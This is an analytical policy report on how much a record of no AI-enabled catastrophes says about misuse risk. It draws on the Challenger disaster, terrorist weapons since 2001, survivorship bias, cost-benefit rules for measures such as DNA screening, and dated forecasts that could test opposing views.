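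A second group used the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have been hitting for 4.5 billion years. On its most cautious assumptions, if the collider were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays should have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would then have been e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero. The group at first wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error." But people needed reassurance about much smaller risks. If the risk of destroying the Earth were one in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37 percent chance (e⁻¹) of surviving. Its survival is not clear evidence against a risk of that size. The group withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it.

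People can make the same mistake about AI misuse by concluding too much from four years without a catastrophe. That record is strong evidence against a rate of one catastrophe a year, but it doesn't refute a rate of one in 50 years.

How low a bound must be depends on the harm. Kent starts from British rules for nuclear waste, which do not accept more than a one in a million yearly chance of an event that would kill about five people. Scaled to the whole human population, that standard allows a yearly risk of extinction of about 10⁻¹⁵. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by the philosopher Huw Price, argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. As a very crude upper limit for a technology that might threaten the species, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, which is a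 looser standard than Kent's.

The record on misuse falls far short of both standards. Thirty-five years without a terrorist biological attack that killed more than 50 people put an upper bound of 8 percent on the annual chance of one. If every such attack were a pandemic that killed 30 million people, the expected toll could be as high as 2.4 million deaths a year. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, but the evidence that it is lower must come from something other than this record.

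An argument for safety can also simply be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The full chance is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues consider even this optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. A second, independent argument for safety helps, because both would then have to fail.

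Allowing for the chance that an estimate is wrong makes a large difference to someone who calls the risk of catastrophic misuse negligible. If that person admits a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case would be 1 percent a year, the overall risk is at least 0.1 percent a year. The allowance makes little difference to someone who already puts the risk at 1 percent a year.

### Challenger

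The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew. Cold had stiffened the rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. Earlier flights had come back with damaged rings, but officials had treated the success of those flights as evidence that the damage was acceptable.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman tried to explain why NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. But 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful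 selection of parts and inspection might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. The chance of such a run was 0.99²⁴, or 79 percent, if the engineers were right that 1 flight in 100 would fail, and almost 100 percent if the managers were right that it was 1 in 100,000. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so the record barely helped in choosing between two estimates that differed by a factor of 1,000. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost shuttles on two of 135 missions, or about one in 68.

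The record was also less clean than the list of safe landings suggested. On one earlier flight, hot gas had eaten through a third of a ring's radius. Officials claimed "a safety factor of three" because a ring in a test had failed only when the cut was three times as deep. Feynman compares this to a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was designed to carry, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Engineers had not designed the rings to erode, and the damage varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody fully understood, so nobody could be confident that it would not be three times worse the next time.

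Conditions changed at the next launch, which took place in colder weather than any before it. Price recounts that engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier and argued for hours against launching. Their managers first agreed, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. The engineers had no large sample of cold launches to cite, but they had designed the system, and their knowledge of how it could fail was better evidence than 24 successes in warmer weather.

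Some people interpreting the autumn 2026 intrusions have repeated the officials' mistake. Attackers have gained privileged access to many organisations and gone no further than theft or spying. We can count the absence of worse harm as a safety margin only if we know why they stopped. If criminals stop because wrecking a power grid would earn them nothing, that will probably still be true next year. But if they stop because current models fail at a later step of the attack, the next model may be able to complete it.

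### Terrorists and advanced weapons since 2001

The history of terrorism since 2001 gives sceptics a much better record to cite. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, American leaders expected terrorists to use weapons of mass destruction, and Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a biohazard suit. They had some reason to worry. Osama bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist who showed him a sketch of a bomb, and in November 2001 bin Laden told a journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons. Fear that Iraq might give such weapons to terrorists helped lead to the 2003 invasion. Iraq turned out not to have them, and the invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians.

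Terrorists achieved far less with such weapons. From late 2006 to mid-2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs. The gas made hundreds of people ill, but Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, said the blasts, not the chlorine, caused the deaths. The group's successor, Islamic State, had about 30,000 fighters and for a time taxed a population larger than New York City's. It used chlorine dozens of times. Between 2015 and 2017 it also made mustard gas, but at low concentrations compared with the gas that armies used in the First World War. Militants in Britain in 2003 and Germany in 2018 tried to make ricin but never managed to use it.

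Warnings about cyberterrorism have a similar history. In 2009 President Obama said that acts of terror could come from "a few key strokes on the computer." Seventeen years later, nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Terrorists have meanwhile kept killing people with guns, knives and vehicles. On New Year's Day 2025, for example, a supporter of Islamic State killed 14 people in New Orleans with a truck.

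This record is informative because it comes close to meeting the conditions. Several organisations wanted these weapons and had money, educated recruits and years to work. Of the 79 jihadists behind five major attacks on Western targets between 1993 and 2005, more than half had attended university, and most of those with a known university background had studied a scientific or technical subject. The effects of a chemical attack appear within hours, and most terrorists want their attacks to be seen.

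The evidence is much better for chemical weapons than for biological ones. If Islamic State carried out 50 chlorine attacks and the gas never killed more than 50 people in any one attack, the upper bound on the chance that such an attack kills more than 50 is about 6 percent. Biological weapons have had far fewer trials, because hardly any group got as far as releasing a pathogen.

Security efforts also explain part of the record. American forces and intelligence officers worked to secure Iraq's chlorine tanks and killed or captured many of the bombers. The record therefore shows what terrorists could do while armies and police were pursuing them, so it is reassuring only as long as those efforts continue.

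How far the record applies to the age of AI depends on why these groups failed or did not try. Part of the reason is that terrorists have quickly adopted new ways to communicate, from newspapers to livestreaming, but mostly prefer weapons that are cheap, reliable and easy to get. In the 1970s, the Provisional IRA timed its bombs with a Swiss timer made to remind drivers when their parking was about to expire. AI gives terrorists no obvious reason to change this preference, so this part of the record should remain a good guide to their behavior.

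The other part was inability, which AI might reduce. In August 2026 Stanford scientists announced that they had made 16 new viruses designed with an AI program. These viruses do not cause disease in people and could be used to kill harmful bacteria. Terrorists in 2003 had no such tools, so their failures are weak evidence about what a group with these tools and a working laboratory could do.

The record on cyberterrorism is the one that a change in terrorists' abilities would most easily undermine. If terrorists have avoided destructive hacking because a blackout frightens people less than a massacre does, they will probably keep avoiding it. But if they lacked the skill, that obstacle shrank in July 2026, when ARTEX became available for anyone to download. In that case, only the months since July test what terrorists can do with such tools.

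### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

A record can also look clean because nobody would have survived to see anything else. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, illustrate this with an enormous volcanic eruption. Let *P* be the chance of such an eruption in a given period, and *Q* the chance that humanity survives one. Among the possible histories in which people are still alive afterwards, the share that include an eruption is

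PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If *P* is 50 percent and *Q* is 10 percent, the frequency that survivors observe is 0.05/0.55, or one in 11. Survivors who took this as the true risk would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive an eruption, everyone alive would find a clean record, however high the risk had been. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record gives no reason to think events of that kind are unlikely. They criticise the LHC safety review for citing the survival of the solar system as evidence of safety.

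In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to avoid survivorship bias by looking at objects whose destruction people on Earth would have survived, such as other planets and distant stars. This test doesn't work for one hypothetical disaster, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, because it would spread at the speed of light and we could never see it coming. For that case they used the date when the Earth formed. If such collapses were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that disasters of this kind sterilise a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years.

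In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent replied that Tegmark and Bostrom's bound does not follow for most of the dangers they discuss. An asteroid, for example, can destroy a planet only after the planet exists, so a high rate of impacts would not make observers more likely to live on planets that formed early. In any case, Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bound does not generally cover disasters that depend on human technology, such as engineered microbes.

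Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no bias to correct, because survival is evidence that the danger was low. Suppose humanity has survived 11 periods with one eruption, and the chance of an eruption per period is either 1/2 or 1/11. The chance of surviving an eruption, *Q*, is again 10 percent. Among survivors, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as probable if the chance is 1/2, which is the effect that worries Ćirković and colleagues. But humanity is about 280 times as likely to survive all 11 periods if the chance is 1/11. Combining the two ratios, the evidence favours the lower chance by about 72 to 1, the same ratio as for a coin that lands heads once in 11 tosses.

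Thomas also imagines a Martian studying Earth's history. The Martian would exist whether or not humanity had died out, so no selection effect can distort what she sees. Since she and a human historian have essentially the same evidence about eruptions, they should reach the same estimate. Some philosophers would dispute the argument, because it depends on how people should treat known chances when the outcome affects how many people exist.

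This dispute hardly matters for AI misuse, because almost everyone would survive an attack. If we set *Q* at 99.6 percent, roughly the share of humanity left after an attack that killed 30 million people, the formula underestimates the risk by at most 0.4 percent. The underestimate could become serious only for an attack that killed nearly everyone, and Thomas may be right that it would not be a problem even then.

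A more ordinary selection effect also influences the debate. People can argue from a clean record only before the first catastrophe, so everyone who makes the argument has a clean record to point to, as NASA's managers did before the Challenger launch in January 1986. The argument's fit with the facts so far is therefore unimpressive by itself. But a long run without a catastrophe is still evidence against high risk, because such a run is less likely when the risk is high.

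### Four kinds of attack

The table applies the five conditions to catastrophes that AI might have made possible since late 2022. The last row gives a verdict on how informative their absence is.

| Condition | Common cybercrime | Attacks on infrastructure | Chemical attacks | Engineered epidemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many real trials | Yes | Few attempts at sabotage | Many before AI, few known with it | None known |
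| Prompt effects | Yes, within weeks | Yes, once attackers act | Yes, after preparation | No, projects may take years |
| Visible effects | Mostly | Damage yes, hidden access no | Yes | Outbreak yes, origin perhaps not |
| Stable conditions | No, tools change within months | No, a war would change motives | Partly | No, models are improving quickly |
| No other source of silence | Partly, ordinary defences help | No, governments may be waiting | Partly, police and armies intervene | Unclear, safeguards may matter |
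| Verdict | Strong for 2026, weak for later models | Weak, and almost worthless for governments | Moderate | Very weak |

Common cybercrime comes closest to the airline case. Suppose criminals have carried out 1,000 AI-assisted breaches, and one in 200 causes a billion dollars of damage. We would expect five such losses, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 percent. The absence of any known case is therefore strong evidence that breaches with the models of 2026 cause such losses much less often than that. The total harm from smaller breaches could still be high.

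Most intrusions into power and water companies don't test whether sabotage would succeed, because criminals want payment and spies want to stay hidden. Volt Typhoon, for example, may be saving its access for a war. The absence of sabotage by terrorists and extortionists is more informative, since they have less reason to wait. However, attackers have had tools like ARTEX for only about four months.

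Chemical weapons have the most useful older record, with dozens of attacks that killed few people. Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack is an exception that would cross the threshold, so the question is whether AI will enable more groups to do the same. In 2022, scientists reversed the goal of an AI drug-discovery model so that it sought toxic molecules, and it generated thousands of candidates within hours. This does not show that anyone could make these molecules or that they would be stable. Islamic State already knew about mustard gas and still made a weak version, which suggests that production was the harder problem. The absence of a catastrophe since 2022 is consistent with AI not having solved that problem, but so few AI-assisted attempts are known that most of the confidence should come from the older record.

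Engineered epidemics meet almost none of these conditions. It is uncertain whether one would even be recognized, since experts still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or a market. More importantly, investigators have publicly identified no terrorist attempt to release an engineered pathogen. If there have been no attempts, there would be no catastrophes on record even if AI made an attempt very likely to succeed, so their absence is not evidence about how dangerous an attempt would be.

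## What a clean record can and cannot justify in policy

Governments have to decide what to do about engineered epidemics even though they can learn little about them from the record. Even a good estimate of the risk would not settle the decision. A homeowner who is almost sure the house won't burn down this year can still be right to buy insurance, because the premium is small and the loss would be ruinous.

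### The break-even rule

A measure against misuse is worth its cost if

cut in yearly probability × harm > yearly cost

Suppose a programme to screen DNA orders would cost $200 million a year, and the attack it guards against would do $1 trillion of damage. The smallest cut that justifies the programme is

$200 million / $1 trillion = 0.0002

or 0.02 percentage points a year. If the programme lowers the yearly chance of an attack from 0.30 to 0.28 percent, it pays for itself. A trillion dollars is a modest figure for a pandemic as lethal as COVID-19. Even at $100,000 a life, 30 million deaths would come to $3 trillion.

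A short record could not show whether the programme had achieved such a small reduction. The number of quiet years needed for a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 is about 3 divided by the difference between the annual rates, which gives 15,000 years here. The table gives the results for attacks of other sizes.

| Harm from one attack | Cut that justifies $200 million a year | Quiet years needed to detect the cut |
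|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20 percentage points | 15 |
| $10 billion | 2 points | 150 |
| $100 billion | 0.2 points | 1,500 |
| $1 trillion | 0.02 points | 15,000 |

The more damage an attack would do, the less the programme has to reduce its likelihood to be worth the money, and the harder it is to learn by waiting whether the programme achieves that reduction. For attacks that only just cross the billion-dollar threshold, the programme would have to prevent one every five years to be worth the money.

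Someone who puts the risk of the trillion-dollar attack at 0.3 percent a year should support the programme if it removes a fifteenth of that risk. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.01 percent should reject it, since removing the whole risk would save only $100 million a year on average. But the sceptic needs a reason to believe that the risk is below 0.02 percent, and four years without such an attack do not provide one. RAND took the same approach in an October 2025 report on what would have to be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs.

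The clean record matters more for expensive measures. The person described earlier gave equal weight to one catastrophe a year, one a decade and 0.3 percent a year, and their average estimate fell from 37 to 5 percent after four years without a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, halving the risk was worth up to $185 billion a year to that person at the start and is worth $25 billion now. The clean record is therefore a good reason to reject a $100 billion measure that once looked worthwhile, but not the $200 million programme, which costs far less than either figure.

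In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to the risk that AI kills everyone. He uses a value of life that implies people would each pay $100,000, more than a year's economic output per person, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified, even if the calculation gives no weight to future generations. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that nobody has to think the probability is 90 percent before wanting to act. These amounts are for extinction rather than misuse, but the method is the same.

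The rule's weakness is that it can justify almost any measure if the possible harm is large enough, because any claimed cut in probability then looks worthwhile. But a screening programme that attackers can easily avoid does not reduce the risk, however terrible the harm would be. Supporters of a measure therefore have to explain which attackers it would stop, and at which step of an attack.

### The case for waiting

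A measure can pass the break-even test and still be a poor use of money, because security services have limited budgets and attention. Suppose the $200 million DNA programme would cut the risk by 0.03 percentage points, which is worth $300 million a year. If spending the same amount on ordinary police work would prevent 40 deaths a year, that would be worth $400 million at the $10 million per life implied by Jones's figures. Both measures pass the test, but a government that can afford only one should choose the police work.

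The benefits of AI that a measure prevents also count against it. CSIS points out that AI strengthens counterterrorism as well as terrorism, and software owners use it to find and repair flaws. If a broad restriction on AI sacrificed benefits worth $50 billion a year, it would have to cut the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar attack by five percentage points to make up for that loss. That is more than the whole risk in the estimates by Righetti and by Williams and colleagues. This is a strong argument against a broad restriction whose only purpose is to prevent such attacks, but a weak one against checking DNA orders, which barely affects AI users.

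Alarm can also do harm, and it can reinforce itself. In 1999 Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described a process they called an availability cascade. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily examples come to mind, so each speech or news report about it makes it seem more likely and prompts more speeches and reports. Doubters keep quiet because they don't want to look callous or ignorant. The danger can come to seem much greater even though no one has found new evidence.

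Sean Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, sees this beginning in reports that AI companies are rehearsing for the aftermath of a major attack. Lawson argues that journalists treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat, and that companies benefit from telling members of Congress a story that suits them. Lawson does not object to planning itself, but has seen such scenarios before. In a RAND exercise published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the United States is at war with Iran, and Lawson writes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

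Governments can do great harm when they act on exaggerated fears. The anthrax letters greatly influenced President Bush and his war cabinet, according to the Combating Terrorism Center, and fear of terrorists with such weapons helped lead to the invasion of Iraq. Warnings can also give attackers ideas. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy these weapons were to make.

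### The case against waiting

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or harmful, and those that wait may be unprepared when the danger arrives.

The dilemma does not by itself favour acting, because which mistake is worse depends partly on which is easier to undo. A legislature can repeal a reporting rule, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Sceptics can reply that security rules are hard to repeal in practice, because no politician wants to be blamed for dropping a precaution just before an attack.

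*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence makes governments neglect the risks that are hardest to study. Industries have also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies did in the 1980s. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because researchers had already linked smoking to many deaths by the 1960s, while the AI catastrophes at issue here have not happened.

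Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell propose a remedy that is easier for sceptics to accept. They want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as mandatory incident reporting, independent risk assessments and whistleblower protection. Casado also wants governments to study the new risks before regulating them. Anyone who holds that view has little reason to oppose inexpensive rules that make such study possible.

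Delaying precautions could also set back AI development. Breaking Defense (2026) warns that a major AI-enabled attack could bring the heavy-handed regulation that AI companies are trying to avoid, including mandatory surveillance of users and limits on distributing models. Jason Matheny of RAND told a congressional committee that a major AI accident in the United States could cause the country to lose its lead, much as nuclear accidents set back nuclear power. People who care most about the benefits of AI therefore have a reason to want precautions, but only ones that would prevent an attack, because an ineffective rule imposes burdens now without making a later backlash less likely.

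A RAND commentary published in October 2026 cites the attacks of September 11 as proof that a country can mistake "quiet for peace". The warning is fair, but it rests on one quiet period, chosen because it ended badly. Quiet periods that stayed peaceful rarely prompt anniversary commentaries, so this example can't show how often quiet is misleading.

### Pricing attacks that have not happened

If the record can't reveal the size of the risk, governments need another way to estimate it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. They sort possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. In their model, the average loss from sudden catastrophes is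 a sum over different types:

expected yearly loss = Σ (events of the type per year × average loss per event)

A type of catastrophe that has never happened can still add to expected losses. A pandemic with a 0.3 percent yearly chance and $1 trillion of damage, for example, should add $3 billion a year, but an analyst who looks only at the record would count it as zero.

To fill in the missing terms, one team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The groups would be independent so that the people who write a scenario don't also decide how probable it is. An agency would publish the results, and the process would then repeat.

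Each year the US Treasury describes an invented terrorist attack and requires insurers to estimate their losses. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, had estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose the same kind of exercise for AI.

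Carpenter and the two co-authors expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears, because it gives less weight to implausible stories. That would answer Lawson's complaint, but the existing exercise doesn't do it, because insurers estimate what the attack would cost and not how likely it is. A figure of $240 billion without a probability could easily contribute to an availability cascade. Under the 2025 proposal, underwriters would also estimate probabilities, but they have no more past AI catastrophes to study than anyone else. The exercise would therefore improve the estimate of harm in the break-even rule more than the estimate of the reduction in probability.

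### Evidence short of a catastrophe

Governments can wait for evidence of dangerous capabilities before acting, without having to wait for an attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer or government names a dangerous capability (a "tripwire") in advance and promises costly protections if a model acquires it. Sceptics give up little if the capability never appears, and worried analysts don't have to wait for deaths before the protections apply.

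A tripwire gives only as much warning as the lag between capability and misuse. For a tool like ARTEX, that lag may be about a month, which is too short to pass a law, so the protections have to be ready beforehand. For pathogens, it could be years. Choosing the tripwire is the hard part. Most early attempts came from AI companies, which gave little explanation of how they chose them.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should have to show that their risks are below limits set by a regulator. Its illustrative limit for AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. If that is a yearly limit, the rule of three means that a developer relying on a clean record alone would need about 300,000 years without a catastrophe. The paper instead calls for evidence from tests of a model's behaviour, study of its internal workings and records of its training.

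Probably nobody can yet measure the risk that precisely, since the top of Righetti's range for the risk without AI assistance is 70 times the bottom. When evidence is this thin, the side with the burden of proof nearly always loses. The standard could therefore amount to a ban if applied strictly. Under the opposite standard, governments do nothing until somebody proves harm, so the clean record decides the matter by default.

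Some people defend the second standard by saying that the future of AI is too uncertain to predict. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a blog post responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, objects to inferring "it will be fine" from "we have no idea". If astronomers saw an enormous alien spaceship approaching, people would have no base rate for what happens next, but they wouldn't conclude that the ship was harmless. The same objection applies to analysts who treat uncertainty as proof of danger.

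### Nine predictions about the first attack

Both sides could make a future absence of catastrophes more informative by saying now what they expect, by when, and what would change their minds. The Belfer Center's pre-mortem of October 2026 looks like a good place to start, because it ends with nine falsifiable predictions. Its authors are Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich, the researcher who interviewed former members of Boko Haram. This report uses the pre-mortem's threshold for a major attack.

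But the nine predictions concern how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur, so a year without one would leave them all untested. This fits their purpose, since Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the team hoped to help prevent such an attack or, failing that, to speed up an informed discussion afterwards (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). If no attack has happened by October 2027, it would be a mistake for a sceptic to say that the predictions had failed, or for the team to say that they had survived a test.

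In the same interview, Casper says two things can be predicted, one being that the danger lies mainly in biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Breaking Defense calls for AI companies to give similar attention to conventional attacks, such as bombings. An AI-assisted bombing that killed 60 people would be evidence against Casper's view, but it would not refute the nine predictions, because they don't cover bombings.

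Casper also expects that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. This is hard to refute, because if terrorists used a leading company's closed model, the attack itself would persuade many people that the safeguards had been poor. The expectation would be much easier to test if someone defined "poor" in advance, for example as answering more than a tenth of the requests in a standard test of terrorist questions. Even a year without a major attack would then provide some evidence, because investigators could check which models people had used in smaller attacks and foiled plots.

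### What a quiet year could test

A clean record can count against a forecast that has a date. Lawson relays an Axios report from October 2026 that AI companies expected a major attack within 6 to 12 months, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. If nothing of the kind happens by October 2027, the forecast will have failed. Suppose "expected" means a 70 percent chance, and a sceptic put the chance at 10 percent. By the scoring rule used for past dated warnings, the companies' credibility relative to the sceptic's should then fall to a third of what it was (0.30/0.90). The forecast would be better if it stated how many people must lose service, and for how long.

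The State of AI Report has a more precise test. Its 2025 edition predicted an AI-related security incident severe enough that NATO or the United Nations would convene urgently in response. Outsiders can easily check whether such a meeting took place. A scheduled debate, like the one the UN Security Council held in September 2025, would not count. But the test measures how governments react, so it could miss severe harm if the attack was secret or the Security Council was divided.

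A clean record is stronger evidence when the two sides also forecast events that should come before a catastrophe. The probabilities below are invented, except those in the last row, which are survey estimates by Williams and colleagues. The final two columns give the likelihood ratio for each outcome.

| Event in 2027 | Worried analyst | Sceptic | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
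| One AI-enabled cyberattack does $1 billion of damage | 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 for the analyst | 1.5 to 1 for the sceptic |
| A laboratory trial finds that AI at least doubles novices' success | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 for the analyst | 2 to 1 for the sceptic |
| Police catch someone growing a pathogen with AI's help | 20% | 4% | 5 to 1 for the analyst | 1.2 to 1 for the sceptic |
| People cause an epidemic that kills over 100,000 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 5 to 1 for the analyst | 1.01 to 1 for the sceptic |

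If none of the four events happened, multiplying the ratios would give about 3.6 to 1 in the sceptic's favour, though the true figure would be somewhat lower because the events are linked. Even so, one such year would shift opinion roughly as much as a century without an epidemic, and nearly all of the shift would come from the first three rows. The second row counts only if somebody runs the trial.

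Better reporting would make each year without a known AI-enabled attack more informative. If investigators recognise AI's role in only 30 percent of the attacks where it mattered, a reporting rule that raised that share to 90 percent would make one such year as informative as three are now. AI companies could also publish how many serious attempts at misuse they block, which would help show whether attackers are scarce or safeguards are working.

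The forecasts would matter most if each side said in advance how the results would change the policy it supports. A sceptic might agree to support limits on releasing open-weight models with biological skills if AI doubles novices' success in the laboratory. A worried analyst might agree to oppose such limits for another year if a large trial with the best models of 2027 shows no benefit.
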